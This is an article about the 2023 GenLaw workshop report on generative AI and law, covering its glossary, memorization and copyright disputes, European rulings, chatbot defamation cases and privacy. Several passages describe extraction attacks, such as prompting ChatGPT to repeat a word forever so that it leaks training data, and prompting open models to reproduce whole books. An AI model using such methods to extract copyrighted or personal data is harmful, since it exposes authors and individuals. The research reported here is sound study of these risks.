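# The Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law (GenLaw 2023)

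## The 2023 workshop, its report and how it has been cited

The *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (2023) is a paper by A. Feder Cooper, Katherine Lee, James Grimmelmann, Daphne Ippolito and 31 co-authors on the legal questions that generative AI raises. Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or other content in response to a request. The paper grew out of GenLaw, a two-day meeting of machine-learning researchers and lawyers in Honolulu in July 2023. It contains a vocabulary that the two professions could share, an account of what is technically new about generative AI, a first sorting of the legal issues and a list of research questions.

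The first day, 29 July, was a public workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), with lectures, panels, short talks and posters. On 30 July about forty people met elsewhere for roundtable discussions, and the report records what came out of them. Google DeepMind, where several of the authors worked, lists the report under 14 November 2023. The authors ran no experiments and made no systematic survey of case law, and in places they only recount one participant's proposal and another's reply.

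The report's 35 authors include law professors from Yale, Stanford, Berkeley, Georgetown and elsewhere, computer scientists, company staff and a few people from civil society, such as Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. Thirteen listed an affiliation with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft, including three of the four lead authors, all through Google. The same four companies sponsored the workshop, together with Schmidt Futures, Cornell Law School and ML Collective. No author listed an affiliation with a publisher, record label, news organisation or artists' group, so copyright holders had much less of a presence than the AI companies they are in dispute with. This is a reason not to cite the report as a neutral consensus, though it does not show that the sponsors shaped the text. The authors do not present it as a consensus either. All 35 contributed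 to the workshop, but the abstract includes a disclaimer that neither they nor their organisations necessarily endorse every claim, so a given claim cannot be attributed to any one of them.

Cooper and colleagues kept mostly to US law. They focused on privacy and intellectual property (such as copyright, patents and trade secrets), with some discussion of free speech, product liability and transparency. They left out the details of particular lawsuits and AI products and made no policy proposals. The original plan was wider. ICML's *Generative AI and Law (GenLaw)* (2023), which announced the public day, listed liability for dangerous and discriminatory outputs among the topics. Discrimination is almost absent from the published list of legal issues, which covers intent, privacy, false information and intellectual property. Cooper and colleagues call that list preliminary and write that omitting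 a topic was not a judgment on its importance.

The report has five parts: why generative AI matters so much for law, the beginnings of a shared knowledge base, what sets generative AI apart from earlier machine learning, the taxonomy of legal issues, and the research agenda. A glossary and a short collection of metaphors follow as appendices.

### The basic terms

A model is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output, using adjustable numbers fitted to data. The glossary gives the simple example of a model that classifies a temperature as above or below average for a given city. It has one adjustable number, the city's average temperature. To train the model for New York, someone calculates the average of past temperatures there (the training data). To use it, they subtract that average from today's temperature and answer "above" if the result is positive. Researchers call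 the adjustable numbers weights, or parameters, and a modern model can have billions of them.

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for each word that might come next. After "It is raining", it might give "outside" a probability of 70% and "inside" 5%. A separate procedure picks a word, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps to produce whole paragraphs one word at a time. The text the user supplies is called the prompt, and the text generated in response is called the output. During training, a program compares the model's prediction with the word that came next in the training data, then adjusts the model's weights to make that word more likely.

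In the temperature example, each reading leaves only a small effect on the average. We can't safely assume the same of a model with billions of weights, and some models can reproduce passages of their training data word for word. Much of the later legal argument starts from this fact.

A system is the whole product built around a model, including its filters, interface, access rules and terms of use. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that OpenAI built around the model GPT-4. The distinction matters legally because a filter can stop an output that the model would have produced. What a system shows its users may therefore be weak evidence of what its model can do.

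The legal terms copyright, fair use and tort recur. Copyright gives the creator of an original work exclusive rights to copy and distribute it, and protects the expression, not the underlying ideas or facts. Fair use is the US doctrine that permits some copying of protected works without permission. The glossary lists the purpose of the use, its scope and the amount taken as factors courts consider. It omits the effect on the market for the original, which is also in the statute and has since become central in AI cases. A tort is a civil wrong, such as defamation, that harms a person or their property and for which the victim can sue.

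### The argument from generativity

Cooper and colleagues open with a second meaning of the word "generative". The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain used it in his 2008 book *The Future of the Internet* to describe technologies with a "capacity to produce unanticipated change through unfiltered contributions from broad and varied audiences". His two main examples were computers and the Internet. Cooper and colleagues apply each of the five dimensions of Zittrain's theory to generative AI.

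Leverage is how much easier a technology makes difficult tasks, and the report's examples are programming, creative work and handling complex bodies of knowledge. Adaptability is the range of uses, which already ran from translation to drug discovery. Ease of mastery is how easily people without special training can use the technology. A chat window requires only ordinary language, although training a model still takes technical skill. Accessibility means few barriers to use, whether of cost, regulation, secrecy or language. The report's evidence on accessibility is mixed. A small number of queries costs little, but only a handful of institutions could build a leading model from scratch. Transferability is how easily one person's improvement reaches others. People can share a trained model or quickly describe a good prompt.

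The Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law concludes that generative AI "hits the generativity jackpot" and that no other technology of the previous two decades comes close. Regulators and legal scholars should therefore expect challenges comparable in scope, scale and complexity to those that computers and the Internet raised.

This forecast is sensible because if very many people can use a tool for purposes its makers never foresaw, disputes will arise in many branches of law at once, and nobody can list them in advance. The Internet had that effect on copyright, defamation and privacy law. The comparison also supports the report's practical advice that lawyers need enough technical knowledge to apply the law accurately, and technologists need enough legal knowledge to recognise which design choices have legal consequences.

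The argument about the size of the challenge is weaker. The five dimensions have no units, and the authors give no scores. They also don't compare generative AI with the smartphone or social media before ruling out every rival technology of the period. A wide range of uses doesn't establish legal difficulty either, since fraud committed with a chatbot's help is still fraud, and existing law may deal with it well.

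The analogy is weakest when applied to building a model. By the report's figures, training a single leading model in 2023 could cost hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars. Using a hosted chatbot also means working within the filters, usage limits and terms of the company that runs it, whereas the owner of a personal computer could write a program and give it to strangers without asking anyone. Zittrain's definition depends on "unfiltered" contributions, so it is doubtful that a hosted chatbot counts as a generative technology in his sense. Models with downloadable weights, such as Meta's Llama family, fit the definition much better because users can train them further and share the result.

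This affects how far lawyers can apply the lessons of the Internet to generative AI. Like the Internet, generative AI is used by a vast, scattered public in unpredictable ways. But only a few identifiable firms build it, so rules that would have been hopeless against millions of website owners may work against them. The report's opening argument does not include this contrast, though centralization is the first item on its research agenda.

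*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) reports that more than a hundred lawsuits alleging that generative AI infringes copyright were pending by August 2026. Copyright is only one of the fields that the GenLaw report predicted generative AI would unsettle.

### The second workshop and the GenLaw Center

The 2023 report announced that GenLaw would become a nonprofit organisation for research and education and was seeking tax-exempt status in the United States. By April 2024 the GenLaw Center had a website and a narrower mission than the report's, focused on ways to measure how generative-AI systems behave. Evaluation had been the last of the four questions on the 2023 research agenda. On 15 April the Center co-hosted an event in Washington on the gap between what such evaluations can deliver and what policymakers want from them. The other hosts were a Carnegie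 Mellon ethics initiative, a Georgetown law and technology institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group.

A second workshop followed at ICML in Vienna on 27 July 2024. Five of its eight organisers had co-written the report. Lee, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *2nd Workshop on Generative AI and Law (GenLaw '24)*, wrote that they were drawing on the report's research programme and would concentrate on intellectual property, false information and privacy, which are three of the four areas in the 2023 taxonomy (the fourth is intent). The organisers also used the location to correct the American slant of the first meeting. Gabriele Mazzini and Sabrina Küspert spoke on the EU's AI Act, and Kimberly Mai of the UK's Information Commissioner's Office spoke on data protection. In his live notes, *GenLaw 2024*, Grimmelmann (2024) reports that Cooper and Lee opened the day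 with the idea that every choice made in building a generative-AI system raises both a research question and a policy question.

The posters in Vienna included work on copyright takedown, defamation and removing data from trained models, all subjects that the report had raised. These topics were by then widely discussed outside GenLaw, so the overlap is weak evidence that the report prompted the work.

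Lee and colleagues also reported that more than 400 people had attended the 2023 workshop in person, that its recording had passed 1,000 views, and that the organisers' blog and the report together had passed 25,000. The last figure doesn't show how many people opened the report, because it includes visits to the blog. All these figures come from the organisers, in a text arguing for a second workshop. In the same text they said, based on what people had told them, that the first workshop had changed the research of numerous doctoral students. For the second workshop, in Vienna, they expected about 300 people in the room and at least as many online.

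Whether the GenLaw Center is still active in late 2026 is unclear.

### Who cites the report, and for what

The citations with a clear purpose are mostly to definitions, and they come from people who helped write the report. Lemley and Cooper cite a page of the glossary on memorization, which occurs when a model's weights encode training data that the model can reproduce exactly or nearly exactly. Cooper and Grimmelmann use the glossary for the same purpose in *The Files are in the Computer* (2024). Two papers on recovering training text from models, *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) and *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026), include the report in their reference lists, alongside a good deal of Cooper's other work.

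The clearest citation of the taxonomy and the research agenda is in the programme of the Vienna workshop, which again comes from the organisers. Cooper's *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) lists the report only among Cooper's own publications. The Social Science Research Council, an American research body outside the group, has an entry for the report in an online bibliography, but the entry doesn't show that anyone has built on its ideas.

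The report is easy to confuse with a longer article by three of its lead authors, and doing so would inflate its citation record. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann's *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) is a law-review article on copyright and the generative-AI supply chain, the stages and actors behind a generative-AI system. Credit for the supply-chain analysis belongs to this article, which the GenLaw Center dates to July 2023, about four months before the report. The report repeatedly refers readers to the article for detail, and a later version of the article cites the report.

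These few works are not a full count, and outsiders may well cite the report elsewhere. But none of the scholarly works among them is clearly independent of the report's authors, and the evidence of wider academic use is thin. There is clearer evidence that some of the report's authors kept working on the same problems. In 2024, eighteen researchers presented a poster in Vienna on what success should mean in machine unlearning, the attempt to remove the effect of chosen training data from a model or to keep chosen content out of its outputs. Seven of them had co-written the report. Later that year, Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues published a long paper on the subject, *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*.

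## Shared vocabulary, memorization and whether a model contains copies

The report defines terms because lawyers and machine-learning researchers at the workshop were using the same words for different things. They knew that "privacy" was contested in both fields and allowed for it. Other words caused trouble because one side had never heard of the other's meaning, so people misunderstood each other without noticing.

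To a machine-learning researcher, "pre-training" is the first, general-purpose phase of training on a very large dataset. The lawyers took it to mean preparing the data before training. Anyone who makes that mistake will look in the wrong place for the source of a model's abilities and for any copying inside the model. Cooper and colleagues therefore urged researchers to stress how much pre-training shapes what a model can do. They also admitted that even specialists use the term loosely. Pre-training and fine-tuning are both just training, and a developer who trains a model in three stages may call the first two "pre-training" or only the first. If a contract or statute attached a duty to pre-training, the scope of that duty would depend partly on which stages the developer called by that name.

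Many technologists did not know that "harm" is a legal term and used it for any bad outcome. In a US federal court, people who have suffered no individual harm may lack standing, which means they cannot bring the case. The glossary gives data breaches as an example. The exposure of someone's details may not count as a harm by itself, but the cost and trouble of cancelling credit cards do count. A researcher who shows that a model leaks personal data has therefore not yet shown that anyone can sue over it.

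In machine learning, an objective is a mathematical function that a model is trained to maximize or minimize, while a goal is what the developers want, which they can't write directly as mathematics. A language model's objective is typically to predict the next word in its training text, while the developers' goal is a model that does well on text outside the training data. This difference matters for copyright because an objective that rewards matching the training text can produce a model that outputs passages of it, even though nobody had that as a goal.

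### The glossary and the metaphors

The glossary covers machine learning, open and closed software, intellectual property and privacy. It is for readers who lack expertise in either machine learning or law, and its short entries were to be updated online. Some entries record a dispute, such as the one over the term "open source". Machine-learning researchers call a model open source if anyone may download and use its weights and the code needed to run it. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, objects that this leaves out important freedoms, such as the freedom to inspect and modify the whole model.

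The GenLaw report leaves "privacy" undefined because the subject is too large. Its legal entries include copyright, infringement and fair use, but none explains what US law means by a "copy". That omission has turned out to matter more, because the later dispute about whether models contain copies depends on the meaning of the word.

Cooper and colleagues also examined the metaphors people use for generative AI. They thought that even a bad metaphor could be instructive if one noticed where it failed, as in their discussion of the collage, which they quote from *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*.

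When a user asks an image generator for a cat in a hat, the model works only from its weights and does not go back to the training photographs. Someone making a collage, by contrast, cuts up existing works and splices the pieces together. If the model's output resembles a particular photograph, that is because training encoded what the photograph looks like and the model has in effect recreated it. The output may still look like a collage of several pictures, but no author selected, coordinated or arranged them, as US copyright law requires for a compilation.

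Not every output is a collage of pieces from other people's works, so a claimant can't take copying for granted and has to show that a particular output resembles a particular work. AI companies may still be liable, since recreating a photograph from a model's weights may infringe copyright, just as cutting it out of a magazine may.

The term "stochastic parrot" comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues, who described a language model as stitching word sequences together by probability, without reference to meaning. The metaphor holds where a model repeats the text most frequent in its training data. Critics replied that the metaphor undervalues what the best models can do, and some argued that these models understand meaning much as people do. Cooper and colleagues considered the question of whether models understand meaning less relevant to how the law should regulate inputs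 and outputs.

A language model is also a little like a search engine. Both answer questions asked in ordinary language, and a model sometimes quotes a source word for word. But a search engine looks up entries in a database, while a language model on its own has no access to its training data after training. Its answers usually mix information from many sources. In 2023 they also tended to lack attribution, and some were wrong.

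### Memorization, extraction and regurgitation

Cooper and colleagues also discuss "memorization" as a metaphor. Unlike an actor learning a script, a model does not intend to memorize anything, and the training procedure treats the examples that end up memorized the same as the rest. Researchers use the word as a technical term and define it in ways they can measure.

The authors aren't consistent about those definitions. In the main text they write that memorization and regurgitation are roughly interchangeable, and they leave it to a footnote that some researchers separate them. In the glossary they keep three terms apart:

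- A model has memorized a training example if someone can discover information about that example inside the model by any means.
- A user extracts the example by prompting the model to output an exact or almost exact copy.
- A model regurgitates the example when its output is very similar or almost identical to it, whether or not the user wanted that.

The glossary's version is more useful to lawyers because text encoded in a company's model weights and text on a user's screen may be two separate copies, made at different times and perhaps by different people.

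The technical meaning of "memorization" does not include artistic style. Journalists and artists have described image generators as "memorizing" a painter's style, and the glossary acknowledges this looser use, but researchers who measure memorization look for particular training examples. A new picture in a painter's style is not evidence that the model's weights contain any of the painter's pictures.

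In *The Files are in the Computer* (written in 2024, published in 2025), Cooper and Grimmelmann offered lawyers a stricter definition, under which a model has memorized a piece of training data if someone could reconstruct from the model an exact or near-exact copy of a substantial part of that piece.

"Reconstruct" includes any method, including ones not yet invented. In 2023 a team led by Google DeepMind researchers told ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually produced other text, some of it training data, and the team recovered more than ten thousand examples for about $200. OpenAI had claimed that its training methods prevented memorization. Cooper and Grimmelmann's view is that ChatGPT had already memorized the material and the experiment only revealed it.

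Cooper and Grimmelmann illustrate "near-exact" with a photograph of Ann Graham Lotz. When researchers gave her name to the image generator Stable Diffusion, it produced a grainier, slightly shifted version of a picture from its training data. Cooper and Grimmelmann set no numerical threshold for closeness and ask only that people apply the same standard to the model as to its outputs.

Requiring a substantial part excludes stray phrases. Researchers commonly test for matching runs of 50 tokens (words or fragments of words), or about 25 English words, because a model is very unlikely to reproduce a run that long by chance. Courts don't count words this way. One US court held that "E.T. Phone Home!!" on a mug was enough to infringe the film's copyright, while another refused to protect the longer phrase "most personal sort of deodorant".

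The last element, that the copy must be of a particular piece of training data, excludes most of what generative models do. At a user's request, ChatGPT produced pictures of Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in the English town of Telford. No such picture was in the training data, so the model had combined things it had learned separately. This is not memorization, though the owner of the character might still have a copyright claim. Conversely, a model can regurgitate memorized text that nobody owns, such as an alphabetical list of the fifty US states.

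The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the idea that prompting can reveal what a model contains. He wrote that with enough measuring and translating, one could find a *New York Times* article in a toothpick. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that in his example all the information comes from the person doing the measuring. They asked ChatGPT to repeat the opening lines of *Star Trek*, and then a parody they had just written. It repeated both equally well, so its success with the real lines was no evidence of memorization. The newspaper had much better evidence against OpenAI. Its lawyers gave GPT-4 the beginning of an article, and the model continued with hundreds of words that were nearly identical to the original and had not been in the prompt.

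### The argument that a model is a copy

The US Copyright Act defines a copy as an object in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, with the help of a machine if necessary. Cooper and Grimmelmann conclude that a model that has memorized a work is a copy of that work. People can't read a novel by looking at the model's weights, just as they can't read one by looking at the raw numbers in a PDF file. The US Supreme Court took a narrower view in 1908, when it held that player-piano rolls weren't copies of the music because people did not read them as they read sheet music. Congress gave composers rights over the rolls the following year.

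Cooper and Grimmelmann consider two objections to the view that a model contains copies of works it has memorized. The first is that a model is unlike a disk of image files. The disk's owner can list the files, and any computer can turn one into the same picture every time, but no one can list everything a large model has memorized or point to the weights that encode a given page. They accept the difference but reply that, under the statute, what matters is what people can get out of an object, however it stores the work. The second objection is that the rules on seizing infringing goods list "copies" separately from the plates, moulds and master tapes used to make them, and a model might belong with the master tapes. They reply that a master tape is also a copy.

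That answer is convincing for a tape, which gives back the same recording every time. It is less convincing for a model that produces a passage once in a thousand attempts, and the definition sets no threshold for how often the model must produce it. Cooper and Grimmelmann don't argue that a model containing copies is illegal. A court could accept that the copies exist and still find fair use.

### Measuring memorization in books

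Earlier research mostly reported how much of its training data a model had memorized on average. But a copyright claim concerns a specific work, so Cooper, Lemley and colleagues measured memorization book by book in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). They ran more than 3,000 experiments, testing 14 models with downloadable weights on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that developers had used to train several language models.

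They took 100 tokens from the start of a book, gave the model the first 50 and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. Then they moved ten characters forward and repeated this until the end of the book. *The Great Gatsby*, at 270,870 characters, produced about 27,000 overlapping passages. A single pass through the model gives the probability of every token, so they did not need to run the same prompt thousands of times.

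Whether a passage can be extracted depends partly on chance, because most systems choose each token partly at random. The probability of getting the whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.99, a 50-token passage comes out word for word about 60% of the time. At 0.9 per token, that falls to about 0.5%. A small difference in the probability of each token thus makes the passage more than a hundred times less likely to come out in a given attempt.

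Cooper, Lemley and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of producing it. By this measure, most of the models had not memorized most of the books, in whole or in part. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized George Orwell's *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost entirely. When the researchers gave it only the first few words of the first chapter of *Harry Potter* and had it choose tokens without randomness, it produced a nearly perfect copy of the whole book.

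Both sides in the lawsuits can use these results. AI companies have argued that their models contain only statistical correlations, but that description is plainly incomplete for Llama 3.1 70B, which memorized text from *Harry Potter*. Authors often sue on behalf of every writer whose books were in the training data, but it is hard to argue that all those writers have the same claim if memorization varies so much between books and between models.

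Cooper, Lemley and colleagues chose the 0.1% threshold for a scientific purpose, to exclude lucky guesses, and they accept that a court may care little about a passage that takes a thousand prompts to obtain. The threshold may also make extraction look harder than it is. They report that their later work often recovered nearly identical versions of such passages in a single try. *Extracting books from production language models* (January 2026) found that extraction also remains possible from some commercial systems.

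### From any possible extraction to easy extraction

Lemley and Cooper, two of the book study's co-authors, returned to the legal question in 2026. In a footnote that cites the GenLaw report, they insist that the term "memorization" "is not a metaphor". They call it technical shorthand and regret that it sounds like a student preparing for an exam. Yet the report, which Cooper also co-wrote, uses memorization as one of its two main examples in a section on metaphors. The two positions are closer than they look, because the report also describes the word as a term of art with a technical definition, and a word can begin as a metaphor and later acquire a precise meaning.

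The change of view about copies has larger consequences. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to find that a language model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. Under the 2024 definition, a model contained a copy if someone could reconstruct a substantial part of the work by any method, even a difficult or unknown one. Llama 3.1 70B would contain a copy of *Harry Potter* under either approach. If extracting a substantial part of a book took thousands of attempts, the model would contain a copy under the 2024 definition but probably not under the test that Lemley and Cooper expect.

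This doesn't necessarily mean that Cooper changed his mind. The 2024 essay was about what a model is under the statute's wording, while the 2026 article predicts how judges will rule and calls that result unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented defendants in some of these cases, including Meta and Stability AI, though he had no clients as of July 2026. In The Atlantic's *AI's Memorization Crisis* (2026), he was still unsure whether a model "contains" a book or holds instructions for making a copy on request. If judges decide that a model contains a book, plaintiffs could ask them to order the model destroyed, as courts have done with bootleg DVDs.

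A test based on ease of extraction would have its own problems. The same weights could start to count as a copy if someone published a better prompting technique. Courts would also have to decide whether to test the model alone or the whole system, since a filter can make extraction hard without changing the weights.

Other scholars would give memorization a smaller role. *How courts should treat AI models memorization of some content* (2025), a legal scholar's post on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, proposes requiring plaintiffs to prove memorization of a specific work by showing an infringing output. This would give courts a concrete output to compare with the work, but plaintiffs would have no remedy for a work that is in the weights and never appears in an output. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) goes further, as its title indicates, and describes the relationship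 between memorization and legal copying as still conceptually ambiguous.

### The Munich and London rulings

Two European courts reached opposite results within a week in November 2025. In Munich, the music rights society GEMA had sued OpenAI over song lyrics. On 11 November the regional court found infringement in both the model and its outputs, as Meese reports in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* (2025). *GEMA vs. OpenAI*, a summary by the law firm CMS, calls the first memorisation and the second regurgitation, a distinction the GenLaw glossary also makes. German law allows some copying for text and data mining, which the court accepted as covering the preparation of the training data but not lyrics that stayed in the trained model.

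According to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court was convinced that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in the GPT-4 and GPT-4o versions of ChatGPT. It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing them and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* includes a statement that the probabilities of the memorized tokens were "often close to 100%". With probabilities that high, a lyric comes out on most attempts, so the facts would satisfy both Lemley and Cooper's test and the 2024 definition. The ruling therefore doesn't help to choose between them.

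In the London case, which concerned images, Getty Images argued that Stability AI had infringed its copyright by bringing Stable Diffusion into the UK. This was a claim of secondary infringement, which involves dealing in an infringing copy that somebody else may have made. As Adde (2026) explains in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty argued that making the model's weights would have infringed copyright if it had happened in the UK. The High Court rejected the claim on 4 November. According to CMS, the court accepted that an AI model can in principle be an "article" under the relevant statute, but found that Stable Diffusion embodied no infringing copies of Getty's works.

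The rulings conflict less directly than their results suggest, because the judges applied different statutes to different models and different kinds of work. The London finding was about Getty's pictures, so it doesn't establish that Stable Diffusion has memorized nothing, and at least one version had memorized the Ann Graham Lotz photograph. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* notes that the evidence also differed, with the Munich court relying heavily on computer-science research and the London court on testimony from technical experts.

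Neither ruling is final. The summary of the Munich case lists an appeal as pending before the city's higher regional court. Andres Guadamuz, who co-wrote the GenLaw report, found parts of the Munich reasoning helpful and others unconvincing, and suggested in TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* that the EU's Court of Justice might eventually have to settle the matter. In London, the High Court judge gave Getty permission to appeal, saying that the appeal had "a real prospect of success" on a point no court had considered before, according to the transcript in The National Archives' *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*. The appeal was due before the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, a law firm commentary published in the week of the hearing.

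US judges have ruled on whether training is fair use, and some have rejected the claim that a model is automatically a derivative work of everything in its training data. When Lemley and Cooper completed their article in the second half of 2026, no US court had decided whether a model contains a copy of a work it has memorized.

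## Intent, privacy, false speech and intellectual property

The dispute over whether models contain copies is about copyright, which is only part of the GenLaw taxonomy. Cooper and colleagues sorted the legal issues under four headings: intent, privacy, misinformation and disinformation, and intellectual property.

The report claims that generative AI inherits essentially all the legal issues of earlier machine learning. Developers used to build a separate model for each job, such as deciding whether a product review was favourable. Now anyone can give a chatbot a few labelled examples and ask it to sort the rest. If a bank sorts loan applications this way, the law on discriminatory lending applies just as it would to a purpose-built scoring model. The report also claims that people could use generative AI to commit any crime or tort that involves communication, from fraud and blackmail to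 false advertising.

Both claims are plausible, but they don't separate new problems from old ones. The hard cases are those in which harmful words appear without anyone intending them.

The four headings are also different kinds of thing. Intent is something a claimant or prosecutor has to prove in many kinds of case. Privacy is an interest that people have, false speech is a type of content, and intellectual property is a field of law. A fake sexual picture of a real person can raise questions of intent, privacy and false speech at once. The taxonomy therefore works better as a checklist than as a way to assign each dispute to one heading, which may be enough for a list the report calls preliminary.

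### Intent

Fraud requires intent, so someone who makes a false statement but honestly believes it does not commit fraud. Other rules do not require intent, and a manufacturer is liable for injuries from a defective product even if it did not intend the harm. Rules that depend on a state of mind are hard to apply to generative AI. A language model can output a false and damaging claim about someone that would be defamation if a person had made it, even though no one intended the claim or knew about it.

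One workshop participant suggested using *respondeat superior*, the doctrine that makes employers liable for wrongs their employees commit on the job. The AI system would count as the employee and its user as the employer. The doctrine is attractive because the employer's own state of mind is irrelevant. If a delivery driver carelessly runs someone over, the company pays, however careful its managers were. Another participant replied that the employer is liable only if the employee did something wrong, and for many wrongs that depends on what the employee intended, so a court would still have to ask what the AI system intended. Cooper and colleagues concluded that the doctrine might have a role but would not avoid the difficult questions.

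*Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided in May 2025, shows another problem with the proposal. A journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and the output falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling from a gun-rights foundation. Riehl found within 90 minutes that this was untrue. Under the proposal, he would be the employer and therefore liable for the false statement, even though he was its audience. The proposal makes more sense for a user who uses a system to deal with other people, such as a shop whose chatbot answers customers.

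The court ruled for OpenAI without relying on any theory of the chatbot's intentions. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the order at length. The court found that a reader in Riehl's position, who had seen OpenAI's warnings and knew that ChatGPT sometimes invents things, would not have taken the output as fact. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent or that it acted with actual malice, which US public figures must prove. Actual malice means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. Walters also admitted that he had suffered no damage.

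Walters argued that releasing a chatbot known to make errors was negligent in itself. The court answered that this would be strict liability, because no developer could then run a language model, however careful it was. Goldman, a law professor, thought the case was too weak to teach much. He also observed that if warnings are enough to defeat a claim, there is little point in bringing these suits.

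A Delaware judge has since been less willing to rely on warnings. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Google over 22 outputs from August to October 2025, including invented accusations of rape and an invented shooting. In July 2026, the judge refused to dismiss the case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). Before either side had produced evidence, she would not assume what warnings users had seen. To prove malice, she wrote, a plaintiff suing an organisation must ultimately prove the state of mind of the individuals responsible for the publication. Starbuck says that Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August, before any of the 22 outputs. If the letters identified these falsehoods and reached people who could have stopped them, those people may have acted with malice by doing nothing. In The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), Eugene Volokh, a law professor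 who writes about AI and libel, likewise wrote that the relevant knowledge is the company's, not the AI's.

On this approach, a complaint can give people at the company the knowledge they lacked when the model first produced the falsehood. This is a workable answer to the objection about intent, but only for falsehoods that continue after someone complains. It doesn't help a public figure if a single output harms them before anyone at the company has heard of it.

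Starbuck is still a long way from winning. At this stage, Delaware judges ask only whether success is possible, and Google assumed for the sake of argument that an AI output can be defamatory. Adams even let Starbuck rely on the chatbot's "admissions" that Google had engineered a bias against him and that 2,843,917 users had received false statements about him. Google objected that Starbuck calls the chatbot unreliable and then asks the court to believe it. The objection is strong, because a chatbot can output a precise number without counting anything.

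A private company may have an easier case. Wolf River Electric, a solar firm in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025 because an AI Overview, the summary that appears with Google's search results, falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued the firm. Customers then cancelled contracts, and Wolf River wants more than $100 million, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025) points out that Wolf River, unlike Walters, can prove a loss, and that people tend to trust AI text more when it is built into a search engine. The reasoning in *Walters* depended on a sceptical reader, so it may not apply here. A federal court sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts in January 2026.

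A Munich court treated false claims in AI Overviews as Google's own content, according to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026). The ruling puts responsibility on the company that runs the system, whereas the workshop proposal would have put it on the user. MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reports that Google is challenging the ruling.

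The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) counted only nine such libel cases in US courts by June 2026, far fewer than the copyright suits. The two newest claims are closer to ordinary newspaper libel because they allege that an AI summary exaggerated the accusations in real documents.

Some scholars would judge AI outputs by their value to the listener instead of by the speaker's intent. Cooper and colleagues saw that this approach would give people a free-speech basis for a right to use generative AI, but they doubted that it could protect users from false outputs. It helps a defamation plaintiff like Starbuck even less, because he is neither the speaker nor the listener.

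### Privacy

Computer scientists often define privacy as something they can calculate, usually differential privacy, which is a guarantee about single records. It compares two datasets that are identical except that one contains your record. A training procedure is differentially private if the probability of any given set of results from one dataset is at most e^ε times the probability from the other. The developer chooses ε, and smaller values give more protection. At ε = 0.1, including your record can raise the probability of a result by at most about 10.5%, so someone who examines the trained model learns very little about whether you were in the data.

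Privacy in law depends on social norms and reasonable expectations. A doctor may tell a specialist about a patient's illness, but telling the patient's employer the same thing is a violation. A court first has to work out which norms apply, then whether someone broke them. A legal expert at the workshop warned that the mere desire to quantify a concept like privacy can cause problems.

Training data from the web makes the mismatch worse. Differential privacy protects individual records, so someone has to decide what counts as a record. In a simple hospital database each patient may be one row, but on the web a person's address might appear on 50 pages. If each page is a record and ε is 0.1, the 50 pages could change the probability of an output by a factor of up to e^5, or about 148, which protects that person very little. The guarantee is also the same for a leaked medical file and a press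 release, because it doesn't account for whether a page should have been public.

Cooper and colleagues also worried that a model could reveal something sensitive by linking scattered facts, which a traditional search engine finds one at a time. Suppose one web page names a woman's employer, another gives her running club's weekly route and a third shows her front door. Each is fairly harmless alone, but a stalker could combine them to work out where to wait for her. A chatbot that searches the web could connect them even if none were in its model's weights, so a guarantee about training would not protect her.

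In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, issued an opinion on whether a model trained on personal data can count as anonymous. It told the authorities to decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training set, or obtain such data through queries, using any means reasonably likely to be used. Otherwise data protection law applies to the model itself, and unlawful training may affect whether a company can lawfully use the model later.

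This resembles the dispute over copies, but the Board's threshold is lower. If a model outputs a passage once in a thousand attempts, it probably contains no copy under the test Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to adopt. But a model that outputs someone's private phone number that often could well fail the Board's test, because a simple script can prompt it a thousand times.

### False speech and the deepfake dispute

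In the GenLaw taxonomy, misinformation is false or misleading material, regardless of intent, and disinformation is deliberate misinformation. An example of misinformation is a foraging guide that was written with a language model's help and was wrong about which mushrooms are poisonous. Some laws prohibit falsehoods, such as lies about people or products. Others allow them on the assumption that lies will be fairly rare and easy to counter. That assumption becomes less safe when anyone can easily produce plausible falsehoods in bulk.

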